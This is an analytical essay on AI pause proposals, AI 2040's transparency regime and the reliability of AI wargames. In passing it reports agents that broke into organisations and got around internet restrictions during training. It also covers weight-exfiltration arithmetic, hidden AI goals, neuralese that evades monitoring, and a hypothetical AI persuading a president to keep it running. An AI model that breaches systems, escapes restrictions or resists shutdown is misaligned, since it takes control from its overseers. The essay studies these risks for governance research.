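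The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Within 120 days, countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, while inspectors checked that nobody was training a prohibited model. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval on site before any run in the middle band of the table, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone playing a chief executive should therefore consider that a private company would have to show its code and training data to a rival government's representatives.

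Countries that didn't join would be unable to buy AI chips from members, but they could still rent supervised chips in member countries unless the coalition decided otherwise. The pause would therefore preserve access to AI and also use it as a reward for joining. The agreement would end only once safety researchers had years of successful results and broadly agreed on their methods, and once there were strong controls on misuse and a monitored international project to continue development. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might fail before then, because a state outside it or a covert project inside it might get too close to superintelligence.

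The training limits would not determine what happens to a withheld model. Under these limits, a company that finished one the day before the agreement began could keep using it in-house without releasing it. No one else could train an equivalent, so the company's advantage could last as long as the pause. A modeller using the agreement would have to add a rule for such models.

The plan to leave existing services running also depends on how capable those services are. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warn that a later agreement might also have to control what finished models do, which would be more invasive and harder to verify. That warning had become more pressing by late 2026, when OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated "High" for contributing to AI research. A simulation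 of a pause starting then should not assume that stopping new training would stop existing models from helping to improve AI.

### The partial pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped far less in 2026 than either MIRI proposal would require. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. Axios reported in August that the pause affected training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until August 28. GPT-6 Astra went on sale six days later.

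In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. It continued to sell Claude, and 9to5Mac reported the release of a new version, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

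OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Associated Press connected it with agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI would restart training only once it had enough confidence in additional safeguards. It had already released GPT-6 Astra when it announced the pause, and press reports described the measure as a pause in training, not a withdrawal from the market.

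OpenAI's August pauses had ended well before December, and the several weeks Anthropic had described would have passed too. It is less clear whether Anthropic's external evaluations had resumed. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the restriction on using its best models with tools had at least partly ended. The release doesn't show when training resumed, because OpenAI could have done most of the work on that model before September 20.

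Each company acted alone, and competitors went on releasing models. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, within days of OpenAI's announcement. If a leader is only one month ahead, as in the three-company scenario, it loses half its lead by stopping completely for two weeks. Suspending one kind of training sets it back less, because other research can continue and sales still bring in money. A partial pause is therefore attractive to a player who wants to respond to an accident without giving up the race. It is also hard for rivals to check, since a customer using the same model before and after August 18 could not have told that any training had stopped.

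## Public access during a pause in the AI 2040 scenario

*AI 2040*, a written scenario from the AI Futures Project dated July 2026, describes the United States and China holding back AI development for a decade. Companies keep selling their best models and publish nearly all their research, but the weights and a small amount of other material stay secret. Outsiders can check almost every part of the slowdown, whereas customers couldn't see OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

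### A plan written as a story

AI 2040 presents its scenario, subtitled "Plan A", as a recommendation, not a prediction. It forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. The scenario describes the recommended government response year by year, in order to work out each step instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of the new scenario, explains how the writers decided what happens. The American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes thwarting the Americans when there is something to gain. The writers can therefore explore whether the plan would survive an uncooperative China, although they decide what China does. The scenario can't show whether an American president would adopt the plan.

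In the scenario, American leaders become convinced after a series of alarming new models that they are losing control. They won't slow down alone because they fear China, so they propose joint regulation. China shares their worries and is losing the race, so it welcomes an enforced tie, much as it did in the similar game Kwa played.

In 2029 the two countries halt large-scale AI research and development for about six months. Inspectors can enforce a halt by counting chips and visiting data centres, but limited development requires monitoring equipment that Alexander thinks would take a year or two to get ready. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and spend around five years using it to work out how to make stronger systems safe, before superintelligence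 arrives in 2040.

The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, because most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers keep records of their customers. It assumes that covert projects may have the other 1.5 per cent.

### Models for everyone, weights for nobody

Under Plan A, anyone can use the strongest models and study how companies made them, but nobody can take a copy.

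| Part of an AI system | Who has access |
|---|---|
| Finished models | Anyone, through a product or paid interface |
| Algorithms, code and results of experiments | Anyone |
| Experiments on unfinished frontier models | Anyone who buys computing time |
| Weights, some training data and some settings | No human, including the developer's own staff |

During the pause in *AI 2040*, the public can use AI models but cannot download their weights. This access includes unfinished models, which companies now reserve almost entirely for their own staff. It would be very hard for a company to withhold a model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, because competitors and critics could watch the training run and experiment on the resulting model.

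The project has two main reasons for keeping weights closed. First, users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so terrorists could use a very capable one to design biological weapons, which are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Second, the project shares Barnett and Scher's worry about AI research on hidden chips. On the scenario's default path, only two months separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence, so inspectors who took three months to find the hidden chips might be too late.

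A covert project would probably need longer than two months, because that figure is for developers with far more hardware. According to a reply to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, such a project would have at most about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (Davidson, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Together, these figures imply that the covert project would take about eleven times as long, or nearly two years, which would give inspectors more time to find the project.

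### Two kinds of data centre

Companies train models and run experiments in research centres, and run approved models for customers in separate serving centres. They still own and operate the research centres, which are on shared campuses. American and Chinese auditors, helped by monitoring devices, make sure that every company records its work there.

The centre's records go into two internal databases. The closed one holds the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive material, and no human can look inside it. The open one holds everything else, including code, the instructions that AIs receive and their written reasoning, but only people on the site can search it directly. A third, public database records all the information that enters or leaves the centre. A member of the public could have an AI search the open internal database and report on how companies train their models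 to refuse requests. Everyone else could then read the report in the public database.

Outsiders can also buy computing time in a research centre and get the same access as a company's own researchers. They could test a half-trained model for signs of deception, or repeat an experiment whose result they doubted. A university would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to pay to use chips that the company already owned.

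To prevent anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auctions the capacity. Alexander writes that stealing a model through this channel would take decades, but that depends on the size of the model and the thief's share of the channel. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, like today's Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief could send it out in 32 days using the whole channel, or in almost nine years using a hundredth of it. The thief would also have to disguise the data, since everything that leaves becomes public. The weights also have to reach the serving centres through a much faster connection, which needs its own protection.

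Serving centres give users more privacy. People can send any request, and only an approved model's answer leaves the centre. The operator may keep no record for most purposes, such as chatting or legal work, but full privacy is available only with models behind the frontier. People who use AI for dangerous research, or to build robots or chips, must accept a log of what it does. Guards physically carry these logs to the research centres for safety researchers to study. Any AI that does AI research has to run inside a research centre, under the strictest controls.

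### Why consumers keep their access

The project set three requirements for any transparency rules. The United States and China must be able to verify the agreement without trusting each other, the weights must be secure against a hostile state, and consumers must keep their access to frontier AI.

*AI 2040* treats consumer access as a form of oversight. It argues that people learn much more from using a model than from reading test results or a general description of its behaviour. Under Plan A, the public and allied governments would already be using something close to the best model, so a leak like the one about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would shock them less.

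Ordinary use wouldn't reveal everything, because a model with hidden goals may still work well for customers. Researchers would have to look for those goals in the training records or through experiments, which is a good reason to combine public access to models with public access to research.

The project also wants to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling all the important AI. If people suspect that their government has biased the local AI, they can ask a foreign one. However, the project considers a subscription to a foreign AI to be weak protection, because in a crisis whoever controls the computers can change what the AI does. It therefore wants several companies in several countries to have models of similar strength. The 80,000 Hours interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this as one of the plan's four principles, along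 with buying time, publishing research and keeping progress reversible.

Hardware spreads along with the models. Davidson notes that countries other than the United States and China hold 45 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 in the scenario, up from 12 per cent before the deal. The small actors in Kwa's game held only about a tenth. A foreign government's data centre doesn't belong to the public, but it gives people another source of AI.

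### Four ways to handle research

The project compares four proposals that would meet its requirements and recommends the most open, Total Research Transparency, which is the system described above.

| Proposal | What leaves the research centres | Algorithms leaked | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% | Yes |
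| Filtered Transparency | Approved reports, weights for serving centres, and researchers | About 47% | Yes |
| Algorithmic Security | Weights for serving centres | About 14% | Yes |
| Shut it all down | No new algorithms, because large-scale research stops | Not applicable | No |

Under Filtered Transparency, researchers work inside a guarded area with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors write reports, and both governments approve a version that can leave the area. The result is close to Total Research Transparency if the governments remove very little, but if they remove nearly everything, the public has to trust a small group of insiders to notice any mistakes. The researchers can still go home, taking what they have learned with them.

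Algorithmic Security keeps researchers and auditors on site and forbids them to send any information out, because even a harmless-looking report could contain hidden data about the weights. Governments would therefore learn too little to check the work themselves and would have to trust a few isolated auditors. "Shut it all down" is simpler because it bans AI research that needs a lot of compute, much as MIRI's agreement does. Customers could keep using existing models.

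The leakage figures are very rough guesses, and the project acknowledges that it has no security expertise. They depend on how much of the progress people can easily pass on. A researcher can memorise a new model design but not a huge collection of training tasks, and some methods work only on particular chips or at a very large scale. This may be why a third of the progress does not leak even when companies publish nearly everything. The estimates also leave out timing, even though an algorithm that leaks after eight years helps a covert project much less than one that leaks within a week.

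To illustrate these percentages, suppose legal research makes algorithms 100 times as efficient, and a leak of half this progress gives a covert project a tenfold gain, since two tenfold gains make a hundredfold one. The covert project would then gain about 22-fold under Total Research Transparency, 9-fold under Filtered Transparency and 2-fold under Algorithmic Security. With a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's former compute, it could do about 73, 29 or 6 per cent, respectively, of the work that the laboratory could do with the old algorithms.

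If legal research made algorithms only ten times as efficient, Total Research Transparency would leak less than a fivefold gain. That is smaller than the leak under Filtered Transparency in the first case, so slowing research can hold back covert projects more than partly hiding it does. AI 2040 relies mainly on slowing research. Under Plan A, regulators try to limit new algorithms and have companies improve their models mostly by using more compute.

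### Public oversight and covert projects

The choice between the three proposals that allow new training depends on whether bad regulation or covert projects are the greater danger. The AI Futures Project is more worried about bad regulation. Officials would have to decide which algorithms to ban and when to raise the ceiling on capability. If research were secret, the only experts with current information would work for the regulated companies. Public research would let competitors, academics and courts examine the same evidence.

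Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR employee, describes how hard it is now to assess AI companies without public access to their research. METR spent months assessing the risk that the companies would lose control of their models. It had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to that risk, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss them all. When that group could finally talk to other experts, the experts raised many points it hadn't considered, which they could have raised at the start if the research had been public.

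Publication could also discourage companies from developing dangerous methods. Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. A company might get better results from "neuralese", reasoning in numbers that people can't read, and its competitors might then feel forced to follow. If publication let competitors copy the method immediately, the first company would make its AI harder to monitor without gaining a lead.

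A company might avoid testing its model for bad behaviour if it had to publish embarrassing results. The project expects leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the rules, which would give valuable research to competitors and China. Planned Obsolescence considers the proposal very hard to achieve and expects that governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access.

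The case for openness also depends on covert projects being slow. One reader wondered why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what open competition would have done in about one, especially with most algorithms public. The eleven-fold slowdown calculated earlier gives a similar figure, and Alexander reports that AI 2040's own estimate is more than a decade. But the eleven-fold figure accounts only for the shortage of chips. Every useful algorithm that leaked would shorten the delay, so the estimate depends on regulators keeping algorithmic progress slow.

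### The complete halt, or Plan S

The project also describes a complete halt, which it calls "Plan S". One of the scenario's six authors favours a version in which nobody makes AI more capable for at least three to five years. Development would then resume, much more slowly than in Plan A.

The project would prefer Plan S if the agreement were likely to last and if building stronger AI early on did little for safety or caused more danger than it removed. It leans towards Plan A because it thinks even a well-run halt might collapse within a decade or so. If either plan broke down after three years, safety researchers would have gained the same amount of time, but under Plan A they would have had help from improving AI instead of the weaker assistants available under Plan S.

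The same author estimates a risk of about 35 to 40 per cent that such a deal will dissolve or lose much of its effect within five years. At a constant rate, the risk would reach 58 to 64 per cent over ten years. The deal in *AI 2040* lasts until 2040, so by this estimate it does better than most such deals would. However, the author thinks better AI could help stabilise the agreement, which would lower the risk in later years.

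Like any long halt, Plan S would also give the public years to study the same frontier models. Under Plan A, people would have to examine a stronger model each time regulators raised the ceiling, but they would know far more about how its developer had made it.

Other supporters of Plan S value its simplicity. Its one rule is that nobody trains a new model until there is very broad agreement that doing so is wise, whereas Plan A requires regulators to make a long series of difficult judgments. The author who prefers Plan A concedes that the first years of a halt would be harder to get wrong.

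One reader suggested going further and destroying many of the existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, so the end of the agreement would be much less dangerous. The AI Futures Project replied that the idea might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little next to Plan A's huge data centres, could give a country a real advantage if most other chips had been destroyed.

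### Davidson's dry tinder

Davidson argues that Plan A would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. He compares the plan to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with dry wood. In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

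A commenter objected that some work takes time regardless of the number of chips. If an experiment takes a week, extra chips won't produce the result in an hour. The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but even an explosion lasting two months would leave governments little time to react.

Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and regulators then ban the ones they consider too dangerous. A country that broke the deal could therefore start using the banned algorithms almost immediately, and more countries would have enough chips to do so as the 2030s went on. Keeping model weights secret would offer little protection against a country that could train its own model.

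The plan tries to deter cheating through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If either country cheats, its rival stops the messages and destroys the cheater's data centres.

Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the chips quickly enough, when a delay of a few days might be fatal. He worries even more that its leaders would choose not to act. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The cheater might also have copied its weights to safety before the attack.

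Davidson's alternative is to stop making AI chips and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. This would make a collapse less explosive, but the algorithms would probably leak to covert projects, and models might become harder to understand. A fixed stock of chips would presumably also limit how many people could use frontier AI. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, though he leans towards starting with algorithms. The AI Futures Project accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if the extra compute brings large benefits, verification works and the threat of destruction is reliable. The threat's reliability is uncertain because no government has ever had to decide whether to destroy so much of the world's economy over a treaty violation.

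### Does open research speed up algorithms?

Another critic argued that Total Research Transparency would speed up the research that Plan A needs to slow, because most advances in AI have come from researchers publishing their ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, owe their success to Google's publication of the transformer. If somebody published an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, rules for large data centres would be useless. The critic wanted legal penalties for spreading advanced AI research.

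The AI Futures Project answered that companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors will get for free. That is plausible for the companies, but their researchers may want recognition, and the chance to publish could attract more of them. According to a comment in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, found this argument compelling when a podcast host put it to him, and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mostly on regulation.

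Restricting research to approved experts would create a different danger. If American and Chinese officials both learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either government could secretly use it to build superintelligence. One participant in the discussion doubted the deal would survive such a discovery. The critic agreed that this would be very bad news, and mainly hoped secrecy would delay the discovery.

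Dean's concession makes the quality of regulation crucial. A sceptical reader imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training method. The American regulator has 200 staff and a backlog of unrelated complaints, so by the time it raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Two months later there are signs that the method makes models more deceptive, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon something everyone is using. The reader thought that regulators could at most halve the pace of algorithmic progress, and trusted them more to control chips, which are physical objects.

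New techniques might also improve open-weight models that people downloaded before the deal. A covert project could start with one of these models and apply whatever the research centres published. Chip controls would limit its progress, because large improvements usually need a lot of hardware.

### A government that makes only good choices

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that American politics would lead to the deal in the first place. For that to happen, political leaders would have to believe by 2028 that superintelligence was near and that they couldn't regulate AI without considering China. The reader thought a government with those beliefs would be more likely to take over the AI companies, using powers such as the Defense Production Act, than to leave them in private hands.

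*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a different critic, rejects even "de facto" nationalisation as the best response to powerful AI. But the reader's objection was about what a government would do, not what it should do. This matters for public access because a government that owned the companies might keep the best models for itself.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes equal access to AI for the public but objects that the agreement has no actual decision procedures, which even two willing governments would need to settle disputes. If China wanted to raise the ceiling on capability and the United States did not, each could use the published research to argue its case, but the research wouldn't settle the dispute.

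In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible and doesn't believe that superintelligence would be almost all-powerful. If he is right, the deal would impose enormous burdens to prevent a much smaller danger than the scenario assumes.

The project's main argument for Total Research Transparency is that it would help governments make better decisions. But to introduce it, the American government would first have to overrule some of the country's richest companies and share their research with China. The scenario assumes the government can do this before the public has any of the information that is supposed to improve the government's decisions. In a tabletop version, the person playing the president could refuse, and the facilitator would learn whether the reason was the companies' objections, the arrival of Chinese auditors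 or the prospect of putting American data centres in Mongolia.

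## How far the results can be trusted

If the person playing the American president turned down Plan A, the refusal might reflect how presidents think, but it might also reflect who was playing, how the facilitator had ruled a turn earlier, or luck. Every finding about release or a pause has the same problem.

### Few games

A few games are not enough to reliably distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose public access has no effect and humans keep control of AI in half of all games. If someone plays one game with public access and one without, there is still an even chance that the outcomes will differ and public access will appear to matter. Kwa's two AI Futures games would have this weakness even if they had differed only in whether a pause took hold. RAND's exercises also had few runs. All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted international cooperation, but this would happen one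 time in sixteen even if only half of all such groups would want it.

Facilitators of Intelligence Rising recall that, in about 40 games, no team about to deploy radically transformative AI chose to wait. This is unlikely to be luck, because if such teams would wait in one game out of ten, there would be only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of seeing none wait in that many games. But the rules gave those teams little reason to wait, and another 40 games under the same rules would repeat that bias.

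### Players who chose to come

People who choose to play a game about AI catastrophe are often already worried about it, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge of their own players. When they play a chief executive, they may withhold a dangerous model sooner than a real one who answers to investors. They may also agree to a pause more readily and expect others to keep to it. Both tendencies would make restraint look easier in simulations than it is for real developers.

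Games may also be biased in the opposite direction, towards release. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warn in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that wargames give players a strong and unrealistic bias towards action. Withholding a model for four hours is boring, so games may understate how often a company would wait. It isn't clear which bias is larger. An organiser could run the same game with sales directors from AI companies and compare how soon each group releases.

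*Wargames as Data* (2023) defends human play by arguing that players, unlike survey respondents, must live with the consequences of their decisions, and that competition makes them care. That is a real advantage, but the consequences end with the session.

### Roles played by people who agree

Players from different professions can still share assumptions about AI. If they all expect AI to automate AI research soon, the person playing China's leader may treat a secret American model as an emergency, while China's real leadership might see a delayed product. The game would then make secrecy look more provocative than it is. It would also make a pause look easier to negotiate, because both sides in the game already agree about the danger. According to Dean Ball, most people in the Trump administration thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely, so a real president might also think very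 differently from the one in the game.

Pieces of evidence that share assumptions are also less independent than they look. Tabletop exercises helped to shape *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project now bases its exercise on that scenario. If a company in the exercise keeps its best model in-house, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, the match only weakly supports either the exercise or the scenario. Organisers could brief some players to doubt that superintelligence is near and see whether those players release sooner.

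### A fixed timetable for capability

A timetable like the one in Adler's session makes release look cheaper than it would be, because selling access doesn't slow a company's research.

A fast timetable also makes release look less useful. At the pace that Landolt and colleagues' estimates imply, defenders could complete only about three software patches, one after another, in the nine months before superintelligence in Kwa's game. The participant who thought that the public's AIs had made little difference may have been right only about short games. The same timetable makes a pause look indispensable, since little else could provide the time defenders need. Starting some games three years before superintelligence would test both conclusions.

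### Deciding what a superhuman AI can do

A facilitator has to rule on moves by a character more intelligent than anyone in the room, with no real superintelligence to check the rulings against. Suppose the leading company's AI tries to persuade the president to leave it running, and a journalist asks a public copy of the same model whether the argument is honest. A facilitator who thinks superhuman persuasion is almost irresistible will have the president give in, so public access makes no difference, while one who expects the two copies to contradict each other will let the journalist expose the AI.

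Whether an agreement to pause holds also depends on the facilitator's beliefs. A facilitator who thinks a superhuman AI could find far better algorithms on a few hundred hidden chips will rule that the agreement fails, while one who thinks experiments need large data centres will rule that it holds. Each facilitator makes many such rulings in an afternoon based on the same beliefs, so the errors tend to point the same way rather than cancel out. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargame adjudication, calls the adjudicator the dominant player rather than an impartial controller.

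### How often adjudicators disagree with themselves

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured how much rulings change with the method of adjudication. It used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. For each action, the player estimated the chance of success, and an adjudicator turned that estimate into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein then had other adjudicators set new targets for the same actions, keeping the die rolls the same.

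In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

Epstein compared the rulebook alone with semi-rigid and free adjudication by a single AI judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5), and with the median view of a panel of four. The replays produced 2,268 rulings, and rerunning the single judges produced another 2,194.

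| Judge | Outcomes changed on a second run, semi-rigid | Outcomes changed on a second run, free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

A game whose ending depended on one free ruling would end differently about one time in seven if the same judge ruled again. Switching to the other judge raised that rate by only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, but most of the reversals cancelled out in the totals, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279.

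Some of the exercise's conclusions were more stable than others. In all nine games under the rulebook, the actors adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. That conclusion was based on 190 rulings, and it changed in only one game in one of the repeat runs. The conclusion that the next generation of agents resumed its predecessors' work was based on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which this happened varied from six to nine. The conclusion about public access in Kwa's game could easily be based on fewer than 15 rulings.

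A judge tied to a rulebook was bound to vary less, so the new finding is how much less. The steadier rulings weren't necessarily better. No human wargamer has ruled on the same actions, and if the rulebook overstates how much open weights help rivals, the rulings will repeat that error every time. The study also covers only one exercise and reruns only two judges. Its players followed a script, so they couldn't respond when a ruling changed.

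Epstein founded the Long Game Project, a consultancy that runs wargames, including this exercise, and could profit from wider use of these methods. Claude wrote the analysis scripts and drafted the text, which Epstein reviewed and revised. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

### Language models in the players' seats

Language models can also play the companies. In one simulation from May 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play their own developer. A turn lasts a year, and each company takes up to two of seven actions:

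- buying compute
- speeding up the construction of power supplies and data centres
- investing capital
- building influence
- publishing a narrative to shift a company's values
- weakening a competitor
- lobbying its government

Releasing a model isn't one of the actions players can take. Companies earn money automatically, in proportion to their influence multiplied by their compute, so the simulation can't show what a company would lose by withholding its best system. The players also always tell the truth about their actions, so no company can hold a secret lead.

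The simulation's developers ran dozens of games of three turns each and reported impressions rather than counts. Games in which the companies exchanged messages received higher scores for general prosperity. A breakthrough in understanding how AI works encouraged openness, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to hoard resources. Claude improved most from its starting position, but no company won outright. However, Claude, GPT and Gemini were also on the juries that scored the players, while DeepSeek was not. Part of the scoring formula rewarded honesty and restraint, and strategies changed when the developers changed the formula's weights. Cooperative play may therefore show only that the models understood how to score points.

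Other games suggest that models can be oddly unwilling to give way. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises as opposing leaders. No model ever chose any of the eight accommodating options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender, even when it was losing. The mildest option any of them chose was to return to the starting line, which they did in about 7 per cent of moves. If such models played the United States and China, talks on a pause might fail because the models don't make concessions, and an organiser could wrongly conclude that a pause is hard to negotiate.

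The framing of a game can also change how a model plays. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Any game with a known date for superintelligence has such a deadline.

### The case against model players, and the case for them

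Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data on language models, not human behaviour. They think wargames are valuable because people bring professional knowledge, institutional habits and personal tolerance for risk, and can explain themselves afterwards. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats much more than backing down. Panda and Reddie would use models to write scenarios, help adjudicators and analyse transcripts, and leave the decisions to people.

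League and Dawson accept that such games are better evidence about models than about people, but argue that AI will increasingly advise decision-makers or make decisions with them, so its behaviour under pressure is worth studying in its own right. That argument is fairly strong for simulations of AI companies, because their executives may well ask their own model whether to release it.

According to League and Dawson, organisers can also run hundreds of games with models in hours, compared with dozens over months with people. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 games about a dispute over Greenland, played by eight models. But no people played the same game, so the results can't show whether people would have behaved similarly. Running one model a thousand times measures its tendencies very precisely, including its biases. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France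 invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before. A model cast as OpenBrain might similarly re-enact *AI 2027* if it had learned the story in training.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people in a simplified AI race that includes no decision about release. In each round, a company chooses safe development, worth 1 point of progress, or unsafe development, worth 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a prize but may lose everything, and this risk rises with the share of its choices that were unsafe.

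People chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds. The seven models' rates ranged from 17 to 83 per cent, and GPT-5.4-nano's, at 54 per cent, was close to the human rate. But GPT-5.4-nano resembled people mostly in its average. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play, and people used all of them. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. A hundred games with one model may therefore contain less variety than a hundred games with different people.

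A model can also make legal moves without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They also replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Retelling the same game as a different story changed how the model played when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Larger models may do better, but an organiser should test this before treating their moves as strategy.

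### A controlled test of public access

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) offers a template for a better test. Four models played a simple game in which each side could attack or do nothing, and each version changed one feature of the original. War broke out in 65 per cent of the original games, 81 per cent of those with a third player, all of those in which the players knew which round would be last, and 43 per cent of those in which they could send messages. Chupilkin doesn't claim that states would behave the same way, but the design shows which change caused each result.

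To test the effect of public access, an organiser could start every game with the same roles, briefings, shares of compute and hidden goals for the AI. In each game, the leading company has just finished a frontier model, and its rivals are six months behind. A random draw decides whether the company keeps the model in-house or sells access to everyone, and the players can't change that decision. If they could, companies might release only when they were already losing, which would make release look harmful. A third set of games, in which the company demonstrates its model but doesn't sell it, would separate the effect of using the model from the effect of knowing that it exists.

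The organiser would also have to write rules for how access affects research, including how many chips the company needs for its customers. These rules shouldn't settle the answer beforehand. If the organiser assumes that public AI finds one dangerous fault a month, the games will mostly reproduce that number, so the organiser should repeat the games with a much higher number and a much lower one.

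Experiments with human players have used some of the necessary precautions. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a US-China wargame that randomly assigned teams to different versions of an AI-enabled weapon and of its crew's training. In *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016), the opposing team wasn't told whether a commander had help from software or human staff, and interviews confirmed that it couldn't tell. The organisers also left several days between paired games to limit learning. Players in an access experiment would know whether the public had the model, but they needn't know that other groups were playing under a different condition.

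At least three adjudicators should each run an equal number of games of every kind, using a rulebook they may adjust if they record why. A second adjudicator should rule again on a sample of moves without seeing how the game ended. Before the first game, the organiser would write down how to score the outcomes. The main outcome could be whether humans still control the leading AI after two years of game time. Others could be when rivals catch up, how many people die from misuse and whether outsiders discover the AI's hidden goals.

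Measuring an effect reliably takes many games. Chupilkin ran 80 of each version, and by a standard calculation the true effect of adding a third player could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. If public access reduced the share of games in which humans lose control from 50 to 40 per cent, an organiser would need about 390 games with access and 390 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise a little over 30 times.

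Several language models could play 400 games of each kind, and people could play perhaps 20 of each. The human games would be too few to measure a modest effect, but they could still reveal uses of public AI that the models never tried and moves by the models that no official would consider.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Access changes the main outcome by at least 10 points, in the same direction for every model and adjudicator, and the human games lean the same way | Evidence for an effect |
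| The whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies between a 10-point fall and a 10-point rise | Evidence against an effect of 10 points or more |
| The interval includes both zero and changes larger than 10 points | Undecided |
| The effect appears with only one model or one adjudicator | Evidence about that model or adjudicator |

With 400 games of each kind, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so finding little or no difference between the kinds would be informative. The margin grows to about 44 points with ten games of each, which would make the same finding almost meaningless.

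The organiser could then repeat the experiment with a halt to new training already in force at the start. If access made a difference of 15 points during the halt and 2 points without it, that would be good evidence for the participant's view that public AIs could matter in a pause. Comparing the two effects would take about four times as many games as measuring one with the same precision.
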